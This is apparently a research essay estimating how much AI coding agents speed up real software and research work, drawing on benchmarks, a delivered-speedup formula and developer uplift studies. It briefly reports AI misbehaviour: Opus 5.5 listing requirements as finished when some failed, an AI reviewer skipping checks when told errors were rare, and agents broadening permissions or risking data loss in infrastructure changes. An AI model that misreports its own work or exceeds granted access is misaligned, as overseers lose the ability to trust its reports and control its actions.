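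Results on the open-ended tasks were much weaker. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Designing an evaluation resembles programming, since the result includes instructions and probably code. But an evaluation can run without errors and still measure something nobody cares about, or something that existing tests already cover. Only a person who knows the field can tell, and may need hours to do it, so an agent working alone gets no signal that it should start again with a different idea.

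Models have still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be one that METR would use. The grades are too few and too coarse to calculate a growth rate, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

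### Research tasks that OpenAI's staff hand over

Real assignments can lack several of the advantages that benchmarks remove one at a time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 18, 2026) covers coding agents in the company's own research and reports that they did worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check.

In October 2026, agents working without help finished 46% of tasks that take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

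Automatic checking does not fully explain why the success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference code. A training run produces a steady stream of measurements, and an agent monitoring it mainly has to notice when one looks wrong. Inference code can also be tested automatically, for correct output and for speed, but it has to fit into a large existing system and stay fast on particular hardware under heavy use, so an engineer's knowledge of that system probably matters a great deal. A test that covers only the new function would miss many of the ways it can go wrong.

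OpenAI estimated both the success rates and the human hours used to sort tasks into bands, so an error in the hours could put tasks in the wrong band. Research tasks also have no shared set of tests for deciding whether they are finished. An agent can finish a task without help and still produce a result that the researcher doesn't use.

The employees chose which tasks to hand over, and their choices may have changed between March and October. The doubling from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if employees now give agents harder work because they trust them more, but overstates it if employees have learned to pick tasks that suit agents.

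Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, in OpenAI's figures for January to July, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Someone had to notice that the agent needed help, understand the state of the work and give new instructions. A high success rate that includes such cases is weak evidence of what an agent achieves unattended.

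### Whether agents are catching up

Agents might just be behind on this kind of work, and do in a year or two what they already do on clean tasks. Or the work might be different in kind, so that progress on clean tasks carries over slowly or not at all. We can distinguish these possibilities by the rate of improvement, but not by the size of today's gap. Suppose the time horizon is sixteen times as long on clean tasks, and doubles every four months on both kinds of work. The ratio will stay the same, but agents will reach each level on this kind of work four doublings, or sixteen months, after they reach it on clean tasks. If the difference is a lasting one, the horizon on this kind of work would grow more slowly, or stop at a level that agents never get past.

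OpenAI's figures allow a rough test. In March, agents finished 23% of tasks that take two to four hours. If success on tasks twice as long, four to eight hours, rose steadily from 13% to 35% over the following seven months, it passed 23% after three to four months. The length of task that agents could finish at that success rate therefore doubled in that time, about as fast as on METR's tasks.

The time horizon is much shorter on tasks from OpenAI's employees than on METR's tasks. A success rate of 46% on employees' tasks that take humans two to four hours suggests a 50% time horizon of around two hours. GPT-5 had about the same horizon on METR's tasks when OpenAI released it in August 2025, so performance on the employees' tasks is about fourteen months behind. If the horizon doubles every four months, Naam's factor of 33 between benchmarks and OpenAI's internal work would mean a delay of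 about twenty months. Both figures depend on uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take humans, and the first also depends on which tasks employees chose to delegate.

METR has also compared time horizons across domains and found that they differ in length but grow at similar rates, as they would if some domains lagged behind others. But most of the benchmarks have known answers, so the comparison is better evidence about progress across different kinds of checkable tasks than about work that nobody can score automatically.

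The Remote Labor Index is better evidence on that point because people judge the results. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from real projects in many sectors. The Decoder reported that its 240 projects are worth a combined $144,000, or $600 on average. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

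In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 projects out of 240. By the summer of 2026, when the Center for AI Safety published *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. Some of the improvement came from the stronger scaffolds that the Center for AI Safety used with the newer models, though the source of the improvement matters little to anyone who just wants the work done.

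Agents have improved on these projects even without an automatic check. But a freelancer is an outsider, so the client normally has to write the requirements into a brief and supply the necessary files. The index therefore shows little about how agents handle requirements spread among six colleagues or unwritten rules in a company's code. The evaluators could also compare the agents' work with a professional's finished work, which makes judging much easier than it is for a METR researcher considering a new idea for an evaluation.

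All-or-nothing scores can also make progress look slower at first and faster later. In the calculation for SWE-CoWork, a 69% chance of getting each of eight requirements right gave a 5% chance of completing the assignment. Raising the 69% to 90% would raise the completion rate to 43%, and 95% would raise it to 66%. The low completion rates of November 2026 could therefore climb quickly without any new kind of ability. Wong's results fit this pattern, with most models below 20% and the best one near 70%. But with the full requirements, GPT-6 Astra passed many more tests and completed no more assignments, so some faults may be much harder to remove than the average one, which could slow the climb.

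The difference is more likely to last in work that requires discretion or choosing what is worth doing. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with the choice of a research direction. Barres and colleagues also compared each model's results with Epoch AI's index of general capability. Pass rates on most checks had a correlation of 0.87 with the index, but for checks on keeping confidences the correlation was only 0.30. (A correlation of 1 means two measures rise together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation.) With only eleven models the 0.30 is imprecise, but it suggests that a more capable model won't necessarily be more discreet. Companies could still train models for discretion directly, so the low correlation doesn't mean the difference is permanent.

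A delay of one to two years therefore better explains the results on tasks with scattered requirements and on finished products that a person can inspect. Research judgement has improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar", but nobody has shown that it is improving as fast as performance on checkable tasks.

### Effects on the speedup

None of these researchers measured a run speedup. In CoworkerBench, each of the agent's turns takes 30 seconds of simulated time however fast the model is, so a faster model has no advantage. The eight hours in SWE-CoWork are a limit rather than a run time, and there is no human time for the assignments to compare with. A successful run on messy work might still be sixty times as fast as a person. Scattered requirements and the lack of an automatic check reduce the speedup by adding waiting, failed attempts and human judgement.

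Suppose that in the task with twenty hours of human time and twenty minutes of run time, the agent also has to ask six colleagues for information. If each takes half an hour to answer and the agent asks them one after another, it waits three hours and the speedup drops from 60 to 6. If it asks all six at once, it waits half an hour and the speedup is 24. If one of them answers the next morning, sixteen hours later, the speedup is about 1.2. A programmer would have to wait for the same answers, but human time counts only working hours, and the programmer could do something else in the meantime. The agent's waiting costs little money but delays the result.

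The lack of an automatic check matters more when runs often fail. With a 50% success rate and independent attempts, the agent needs two runs on average. With an instant test, that takes forty minutes, a speedup of 30. If a person needs an hour to judge each result, two rounds take two hours and forty minutes, and the speedup falls to 7.5. At a success rate of 8%, it would take twelve or thirteen rounds and nearly seventeen hours, almost as long as doing the work by hand. More computing power can't remove this limit. Udinmwen reported that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, and someone still has to decide which results are good.

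When the agent's first attempt passes 63% of the tests, a programmer would repair it rather than rerun the assignment a dozen times. Repairing it could still save a lot of time on a change of 3,000 lines. But the agent's own report is a poor guide to what needs repair. On an average SWE-CoWork assignment, Opus 5.5 listed eight requirements as finished and two or three of them failed, so the programmer would have to check all eight to find the faulty ones.

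## The human time before and after the run

Checking is only part of the work that people do around a run. Someone also has to write the instructions beforehand and repair whatever is still wrong at the end. The delivered speedup counts all of it:

delivered speedup = H / (s + (r + v)/p + f)

H is the human time, s the time to write the instructions, r the run time of one attempt, v the time to check one attempt, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and f the time for final repair. An attempt succeeds if the result is worth repairing rather than starting again. A success takes 1/p attempts on average, and each attempt requires a run and a check. The instructions and the final repair are needed only once.

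Suppose a developer gives the twenty-hour task to an agent that takes twenty minutes per run, and spends one hour on instructions, two hours checking each attempt and an hour and a half on repair. These three human times are illustrative, not measured. If every attempt succeeds, the job takes 4 hours 50 minutes, a delivered speedup of 4.1. If half the attempts succeed, the job takes 7 hours 10 minutes on average, and the speedup falls to 2.8. Below a success rate of about 13%, using the agent takes longer than doing the work by hand.

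| Change | Delivered speedup if p = 1 | Delivered speedup if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Run takes 2 minutes instead of 20 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Checking takes 1 hour instead of 2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |
| Repair takes 30 minutes instead of 90 | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Cutting the run from twenty minutes to two raises the run speedup from 60 to 600 but hardly changes the delivered speedup. Saving an hour of checking raises the delivered speedup much more, especially when attempts often fail, because the developer saves that hour on every attempt.

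### What the formula assumes

The formula counts the run as lost time. If the developer does other work while the agent runs, r drops out of the developer's hours and the speedup is at most 4.4, the same as for an instant run. METR (2026) counted time in roughly this way for seven of its technical staff, using 5,305 records of their work with Claude Code. It added up the ten-minute periods in which a person typed something, and had a language model estimate how long the same work would take without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the counted time. METR regards these ratios as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because people used the agent for work they would otherwise have skipped.

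The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. Earlier results contradict this, since agents tend to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others. Suppose the agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and always fails on the other half, and the developer does a task by hand after one failure. The success rate is still 50%, but the tasks take about 14 hours on average, so the speedup is 1.4 instead of 2.8.

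*GDPval* (2025), which compares models with professionals on real work tasks, used similar formulas for both of these strategies, and *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) goes through the figures. The professionals took 404 minutes per task on average and GPT-5 took about 4.5, a run speedup of 90. But an expert took 109 minutes to review a result, and experts preferred GPT-5's result to the professional's only 39% of the time. The overall speedup was 1.39 if the expert kept rerunning the model until a result was good enough, and 1.12 if the expert did the task by hand after one failure. Experts would prefer a newer model's results more often, but as long as each review takes 109 minutes, even a perfect and instant model couldn't get the speedup above 3.7.

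Finally, the formula assumes that checking exposes every failure. A developer who misses one finishes sooner, so poor checking makes the agent look faster.

### How much repair the code needs

METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 is still the best measurement of repair time. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests in 38% of attempts, but even the changes that passed needed repairs that took about a third of the original human time.

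None of the 15 submissions that METR's reviewers examined by hand could be merged without changes. Fixing them, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes on average, just over half the time the humans originally took, so the speedup in producing mergeable code could not exceed 1.9 times.

Only four of the 15 submissions passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. Each problem might be quick to fix, but every submission had at least three of the five kinds of problem METR looked for.

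These results describe an early-2025 model in a basic scaffold, working on mature projects with high standards. The repair times are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code. If repair still took a third of the human time, repair in the twenty-hour example would take 6 hours 40 minutes, and the speedup would be 2.0 even if every attempt succeeded. A third is probably too high for a job that long, because some repairs, such as correcting formatting, take about as long on a small change as on a large one.

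### What maintainers accept

Newer studies mostly measure whether a project would accept the code, not how long people take to fix it. METR (2026) reported on 296 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by AI agents. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed the changes without being told whether a person or an AI had written them.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. After adjusting for this strictness, METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes on these tasks when judged by the automatic tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers.

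Half is probably too pessimistic for a developer who uses an agent interactively. The agents had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, whereas people normally revise a change after review. The newest model in the study was also from 2025. In the formula, a refusal lowers p only if the developer starts again. If the developer or the agent repairs the change instead, the repair adds to f.

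Cognition has since had maintainers write detailed acceptance criteria for tasks from their own projects. Under the grading described in *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a solution scores zero if it has any fault that would make a maintainer refuse it. Otherwise, it gets points for meeting the criteria, including some on style and readability.

In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, it used the new function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user sees the same text either way, so no test of the program's present behaviour would reveal the difference. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there, so the maintainer would reject the code.

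In June 2026, Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on the full set of 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on it and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. Each model's share of mergeable solutions must be at least as high as its score, because a mergeable solution can still lose points on style. Cognition sells a coding agent, but its own model, SWE-2, scored only 23.9%.

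The record on public projects is harder to interpret because a rejection doesn't always mean bad code. *VeeReview* (2026) cites a rejection rate of 46.4% for fixes that agents proposed on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) covers 353 rejected pull requests by agents and reports signs of a technical failure in only 35.7%. Another 31.2% had been closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the reason for the rest was unclear.

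Counting accepted pull requests can also miss the work people did to fix them. According to *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), an earlier study found that projects merged most pull requests by Claude Code, but nearly half only after a person had revised them.

### When checking can be skipped

If a developer could safely skip checking, v would be zero. In the example, with every attempt succeeding, the speedup would rise from 4.1 to 7.1, or to 15 if the code needed no repair either. Lijo derives the error rate below which checking costs more time than it saves:

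q† = κ / (c − R)

Here κ is the average time to find a fault that is present, R is the time to repair a fault found during checking, and c is the time lost later to a missed fault. Lijo's example uses κ = 5 minutes, R = 10 minutes and c = 10 hours, so checking saves time if more than 0.85% of the agent's results are faulty.

The time a missed fault would waste matters most. Suppose an agent writes a throwaway script to draw a chart, and a missed fault would waste 20 minutes. With the other two figures unchanged, the threshold is 50%, so the developer can use the script without checking it unless it is more likely wrong than right. If a missed security flaw would waste 600 hours, the threshold is about 0.014%. By Lijo's rule for 95% confidence, showing that an agent is this reliable would take about 21,600 results in a row without a fault, compared with 352 for a threshold of 0.85%.

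A strong automatic check can lower the error rate enough that people can skip checking the work themselves. If an agent ports a program and the new version produces identical output on thousands of varied inputs, reading every line may add little. Ordinary test suites are often weaker. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench whose tests people had screened for fairness. Stronger tests rejected 19.8% of the top 30 agents' changes that had passed the original tests. At that error rate and with Lijo's other figures, checking saves time on average whenever a missed fault would waste more than about 35 minutes.

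Tests also normally miss some kinds of fault. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examines the files that define a company's servers, storage and access rights. Of the pull requests in which agents extended such a setup, 24.1% broadened permissions. Roughly a quarter of the pull requests that moved or removed something risked destroying stored data. A test of whether the new service works could pass in all these cases. Small modifications looked safe enough to delegate, but extensions and new setups called for targeted review.

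In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agents' code, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular projects had no recorded review, although some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

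Later evidence on human review is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of the projects with pull requests from agents merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, and only 13% did so in February 2026. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source projects for AI research and development, people reviewed fewer than 30% of the pull requests from developers who run fleets of agents, compared with about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use.

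The formula leaves out time spent on the code after the merge, which matters for code that people will use for years. If the agent's code needs five more hours of maintenance over its life than a person's would have, the speedup falls from 4.1 to 2.0. There is little direct evidence on how much extra maintenance agents' code needs. Lijo calculated that in METR's early 2025 trial with experienced developers, fixes after review took 14.9 minutes per issue when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. The difference could be due to chance, and it covers only the period before the merge.

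### AI review of AI code

Human time may keep falling because agents increasingly review and repair each other's work. If another agent can find faults as reliably as a person can, v could shrink to minutes.

The strongest evidence for this is a benchmark in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), built from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in real projects. Yang, He and colleagues traced each bug to the pull request that introduced it and asked agents to review that pull request without telling them it contained a bug. On 1,000 tasks from open-source projects, Claude Opus 5 named the bug among its five most serious findings 71.9% of the time. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which is five months older, was 47.7%.

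Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge. It also found 64.2% of those discovered only after it, so an AI reviewer can catch many bugs that got past human review. It is less reliable on large changes and on bugs that require understanding distant parts of the code to find. On private code from a large company, agents' performance dropped by up to 25.5%, partly because more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project to find.

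The detection rate was lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), where even the best review agents found only about a third of the known defects. The tasks and models differ, so we can't tell from the gap which figure is closer to everyday use. Neither rate accounts for sound changes that a reviewer would wrongly reject.

Shen and colleagues measured both kinds of error. They gave three Claude 5.5 models 90 changes to Django, a Python web framework, to review. All 90 had passed the original tests, but stronger tests and manual checks showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes at high effort and 67% at low effort. Across all models and settings, about 9% of the correct changes were rejected.

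This was a hard sample because ordinary tests had already removed the obvious failures. It may also make the reviewers look worse than they are, since the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stronger tests checked for 32 of the 55 wrong changes. Each Opus 5.5 review cost only about 9 cents. When reviewers rejected a wrong change, they usually identified the actual defect, which would give the coding agent something specific to fix.

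Small programs with clear requirements are much easier to review. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run code judged 300 short programming exercises. It accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). A reviewer like this protects quality but causes some unnecessary repair.

An AI reviewer's effect on the twenty-hour example depends on whether a person still checks the result. Suppose that half of the attempts succeed, that the reviewer accepts 45% of the bad ones and rejects 9% of the good ones, and that the agent starts again after each rejection. About 67% of the attempts that reach the developer are then good, instead of 50%. If the developer still spends two hours on each, the delivered speedup rises only from 2.8 to 3.2. If the developer skips both checking and repair, the speedup rises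 to about 13, but a third of the results are wrong.

With an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, the same AI reviewer would reduce wrong results from 10% to about 5%. That may be acceptable for an internal tool but not for a payment system. The large time saving comes from removing the human check, and a reviewer that misses nearly half of the plausible faults doesn't justify removing it for important code.

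An AI reviewer might still save time by showing people where to look, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI reviews helped expert developers find additional minor issues but not additional serious ones, and did not save them time.

AI reviewers, like people, can check too little. Lijo had a Claude model review short financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs were wrong. The reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up, so all the remaining errors were in figures it hadn't checked.

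## Speedups measured among working developers

Most of the human times in those calculations are illustrative. To find out how much time AI saves in practice, researchers compare how fast people work with and without it, or with a newer and an older model. They call the difference uplift. Results since 2025 range from a 19% slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving. Models improved greatly over that period, but the researchers also counted different tasks and established the time without AI in different ways.

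### The trial of early-2025 tools

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real bug reports and feature requests and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers submitted their code to the project, made the changes that reviewers asked for and recorded how long they had spent. Their times include checking and repair, so the comparison measures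 delivered speedup.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, which avoids a weakness of some earlier studies that counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both numbers without getting more done, for example by writing longer code that does the same thing.

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a delivered speedup of 0.84. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

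The developers were free to ignore the AI on any task where they expected it to be useless. Someone who judged every task correctly would have lost almost no time by having access to it. The slowdown therefore suggests that they often used AI on tasks where it took more time than it saved, and didn't notice.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and mixed or no evidence for the other nine. One weakness is that the developers reported their own times, although a developer who believed AI was helping would more likely have understated the time spent with it than overstated it.

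The result is now mostly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The setting also left little room for a large speedup, because the developers knew their code very well and METR asked them to split any task longer than two hours. The trial therefore included no twenty-hour tasks, and the recorded cases suggest that agents speed up work most on tasks that take people a long time.

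### The follow-up and its missing tasks, February 2026

METR started a second trial in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. It published the results the following February (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are speedups of 1.22x and 1.04x, but both intervals include a small slowdown.

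If both results for the original group are right, AI went from making tasks take 19% longer to making them take 18% less time, a 1.45-fold improvement in less than a year. But six of the sixteen developers did not take part again, and their results might have been different.

METR considers the new figures unreliable and believes the real speedup is probably larger. Developers who join such a trial must be willing to do about half the tasks without AI. More developers refused this time, and those who expected the most from AI were the most likely to refuse. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models cause "material acceleration".

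Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR that they had not submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that they estimated would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours by hand. If that estimate was right, the data left out tenfold delivered speedups on tasks as long as the one in the twenty-hour example.

A few such tasks can greatly change the measured speedup. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take two hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand and two hours with AI. All nine would take 36 hours by hand and 17.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 2.1. If the developer withholds the long task from the trial, the other eight take 16 hours by hand and 15.2 hours with AI, a speedup of 1.05.

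Developers also left some tasks unfinished after random assignment. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned that way. If the unfinished tasks were the longest, the finished ones make working without AI look faster than it is.

Better AI only partly explains the reluctance. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made doing a long task by hand less attractive. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, although the missing developers may be the heaviest users of AI.

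Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between the two conditions, for instance in how many tests they wrote, so the two sets of times may not be for equivalent work.

METR has considered paying more and running shorter, more intensive experiments. It has also considered randomising people instead of tasks, so that each developer works either always or never with AI. Developers would then have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

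### A language model as the judge, February 2026

Another way around the problem is to let people work as they like and estimate afterwards how long the work would have taken without AI. METR researcher Amy Deng did this using transcripts of seven METR staff members' Claude Code sessions from January 2026, and arrived at the time savings of 1.5 to 13 times.

The estimates came from a language-model judge. GPT-4o shortened each transcript by summarising the agent's actions and keeping the code changes. GPT-5 then judged which of the user's requests had succeeded and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the same results.

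Failed work counted as zero hours, as did setting up the agent and fixing trivial bugs the agent had introduced. The user's time on such work still counted, so failures lowered the ratio. This makes the method fairer than a list of successful runs. But the judge had to infer success from the conversation, and it tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaint.

METR tested the judge by comparing its estimates with people's estimates for 34 transcripts. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually higher. If the judge's estimate were twice too high, a reported time saving of 4 times would really be 2 times. The human figures were also only estimates, since nobody had timed the same work without AI.

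The time people spent with the agent is also uncertain, because Deng counted only the ten-minute periods in which they typed something. Half an hour spent reading the agent's code without typing would add nothing to the total, while a single short message would add ten minutes.

Of the seven people, the one with the highest saving also ran the most agents in parallel, averaging at least 2.3 main agents at a time. The others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Parallel agents can raise the saving because several tasks advance at once, although some of the extra tasks may not be worth much.

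Even an accurate ratio would overstate the speedup across all work, because the transcripts cover only what people chose to do with Claude Code. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours a day coding with AI at four times the usual speed and four hours in meetings. The researcher does 20 hours' worth of work in eight hours, an overall speedup of 2.5 times.

Some of the work developers did with AI would not have been done without it. Such work made up about 47% of the estimated hours in eight pull requests by one staff member. In Anthropic's survey of its own employees, it made up 27% of the work they did with Claude.

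### What technical workers report, spring 2026

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported doing tasks 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

A large speedup can add little value, because people change what they do when AI makes some tasks faster. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of spending two days on it by hand, but the project may have had little need for the dashboard.

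METR (2026) illustrates the effect with an example in which three measures of uplift are 67%, 124% and 200%. The same figures arise if a researcher splits a 40-hour week equally between coding and other work, AI makes the coding five times as fast, and the value of the week is the square root of the product of the amounts of coding and other work done. Under that formula, doing more of one without the other adds less and less value.

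Work that used to fill a 40-hour week now takes 4 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, or 24 hours in total, an uplift of 67%. If the researcher keeps coding for 20 hours a week, they write five times as much code. Doing the new week's work by hand would take 100 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, or 120 hours instead of 40, an uplift of 200%. The value of the week rises by a factor of the square root of five, an increase of 124%.

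So the same tool in the same week gives a speedup of 1.67, 2.24 or 3, depending on what the researcher counts. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) presents a model in which the gain in value lies between the gain on the old tasks and the gain on the new ones. It uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work where the gain in speed is far larger than the gain in value. A judge that estimates how many hours AI-assisted work would have taken without AI measures the gain on the new tasks, which is the highest of the three.

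A more basic weakness of the survey is that people may not know how much AI helps them. Looking back, its respondents put their gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times. METR's first trial was under way that month, and its participants were slower with AI but believed they were faster. The trial is a reason to doubt the 1.3 figure, though the figure could still be right because the two groups are different.

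METR examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the result of the trial.

The sample probably over-represents people interested in AI. METR found many respondents through its staff's contacts and on X, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence, because the question was hypothetical and it had to estimate the salaries.

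### Days with more than 24 hours of work, summer 2026

Epoch AI applied the judging method to 41 core contributors to the public code repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, using pull requests merged from April 2025 to June 2026. Three models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to write each change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate and divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor committed code for that change.

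In the second quarter of 2025, the contributors completed at least 24 hours' worth of estimated work on 2.0% of their working days. A year later, the share was 8.2%. Nobody can do that much work in a day without help, so such days suggest that AI contributed a lot. For someone working an eight-hour day, 24 hours' worth of work is a threefold speedup.

The rise was uneven. The first quarter of the data contains only 101 working days, so the 2.0% represents two days. The share then fell to 0.7% and 1.0% in the second half of 2025 before jumping to 5.1% in early 2026. Measured from the third quarter of 2025, the increase was about twelvefold instead of fourfold. In the last quarter, the estimated work still came to less than 12 hours on about 75% of days.

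The three judges mostly agreed on which changes were larger but not on how large they were. For the median pull request, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true figure were lower than the estimate by that factor, a day's work estimated at 24 hours would be 9.6 hours, which a person could do without AI. The trend is more reliable than the absolute estimates because a judge's consistent overestimation will affect every quarter similarly, unless agents have changed the kind of code that people submit.

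Epoch AI calls its estimates an upper bound on the time saved. The judges estimate how long it would take to reproduce the exact merged change, which an engineer without AI might never have written. Suppose an agent solves a problem with 2,000 lines of code that would take 30 hours to write by hand, while an engineer would have solved it with 300 lines in six hours. The judge would estimate 30 hours, but AI saved at most six.

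The totals also leave out work that was never merged, and hours can end up on the wrong day if someone works for several days before committing code. A day with 24 hours of estimated work may therefore include some work from the previous day.

### Robotics engineers on two days, October 2026

Not every recent comparison favours AI. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers at AKE Technologies, a company that programs industrial robots. Each had at least seven years of experience with the simulation software they used. Customer data are confidential, so the agent had to run on the company's own server. It was Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open model far weaker than the leading ones.

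The head of the robot programming team set six tasks from the company's normal work, each with a time limit of 30 to 60 minutes. On the first day, two engineers used the agent in the morning and worked without AI in the afternoon, and the other two did the reverse. Three of the four returned eight weeks later for similar tasks and swapped conditions, so they worked without AI on the types of task they had previously done with the agent. The fourth couldn't attend.

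| | Finished in time with the agent | Finished in time without AI |
|---|---|---|
| First day | 3 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Second day | 1 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The solutions made with the agent also worked less well. The team head scored how well each solution worked, with 3 meaning it met the company's expectations. Those made with the agent averaged 1.7 on the first day and 1.8 on the second, compared with 2.3 on both days for those made without AI. The team head knew which solutions came from the agent, so these scores could be biased, but the completion times don't depend on anyone's opinion.

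The engineers used the agent for every change, even to add or remove a comma. Its first answer was often a good start, but it then rewrote large parts of the program for each small correction. In long conversations, it drifted away from solutions that had been nearly right. It also couldn't see the simulated robot, which the engineers use to check movements.

Between the two days, Fares and Herbold gave the agent automatic access to the programming manual and a set of rules. An automatic check found 25 breaches of the company's coding standards in the agent's solutions on the first day and 16 on the second, when there were fewer solutions to check. The code became tidier, but the engineers didn't finish more tasks.

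The agent kept up with the engineers on only one type of task, writing movement routines between every pair of positions in a set. This work is repetitive and fully specified. The engineer with the most AI experience took 18 minutes to do it by hand on the first day and 15 minutes with the agent on the second.

The study had four participants and used a weak model, so it provides little evidence about what the best agents could do for these engineers. It is better evidence of how well agents work for a small company that can't send its code to an outside provider. As in METR's first trial, the participants stayed keen on AI. The three who came on both days wanted to use it slightly more after the second day than after the first.

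### Two models on one fixed task, November 2026

On November 30, METR published a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), that avoids the refusals because nobody has to work without AI. All participants worked on the same task, making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time and was randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

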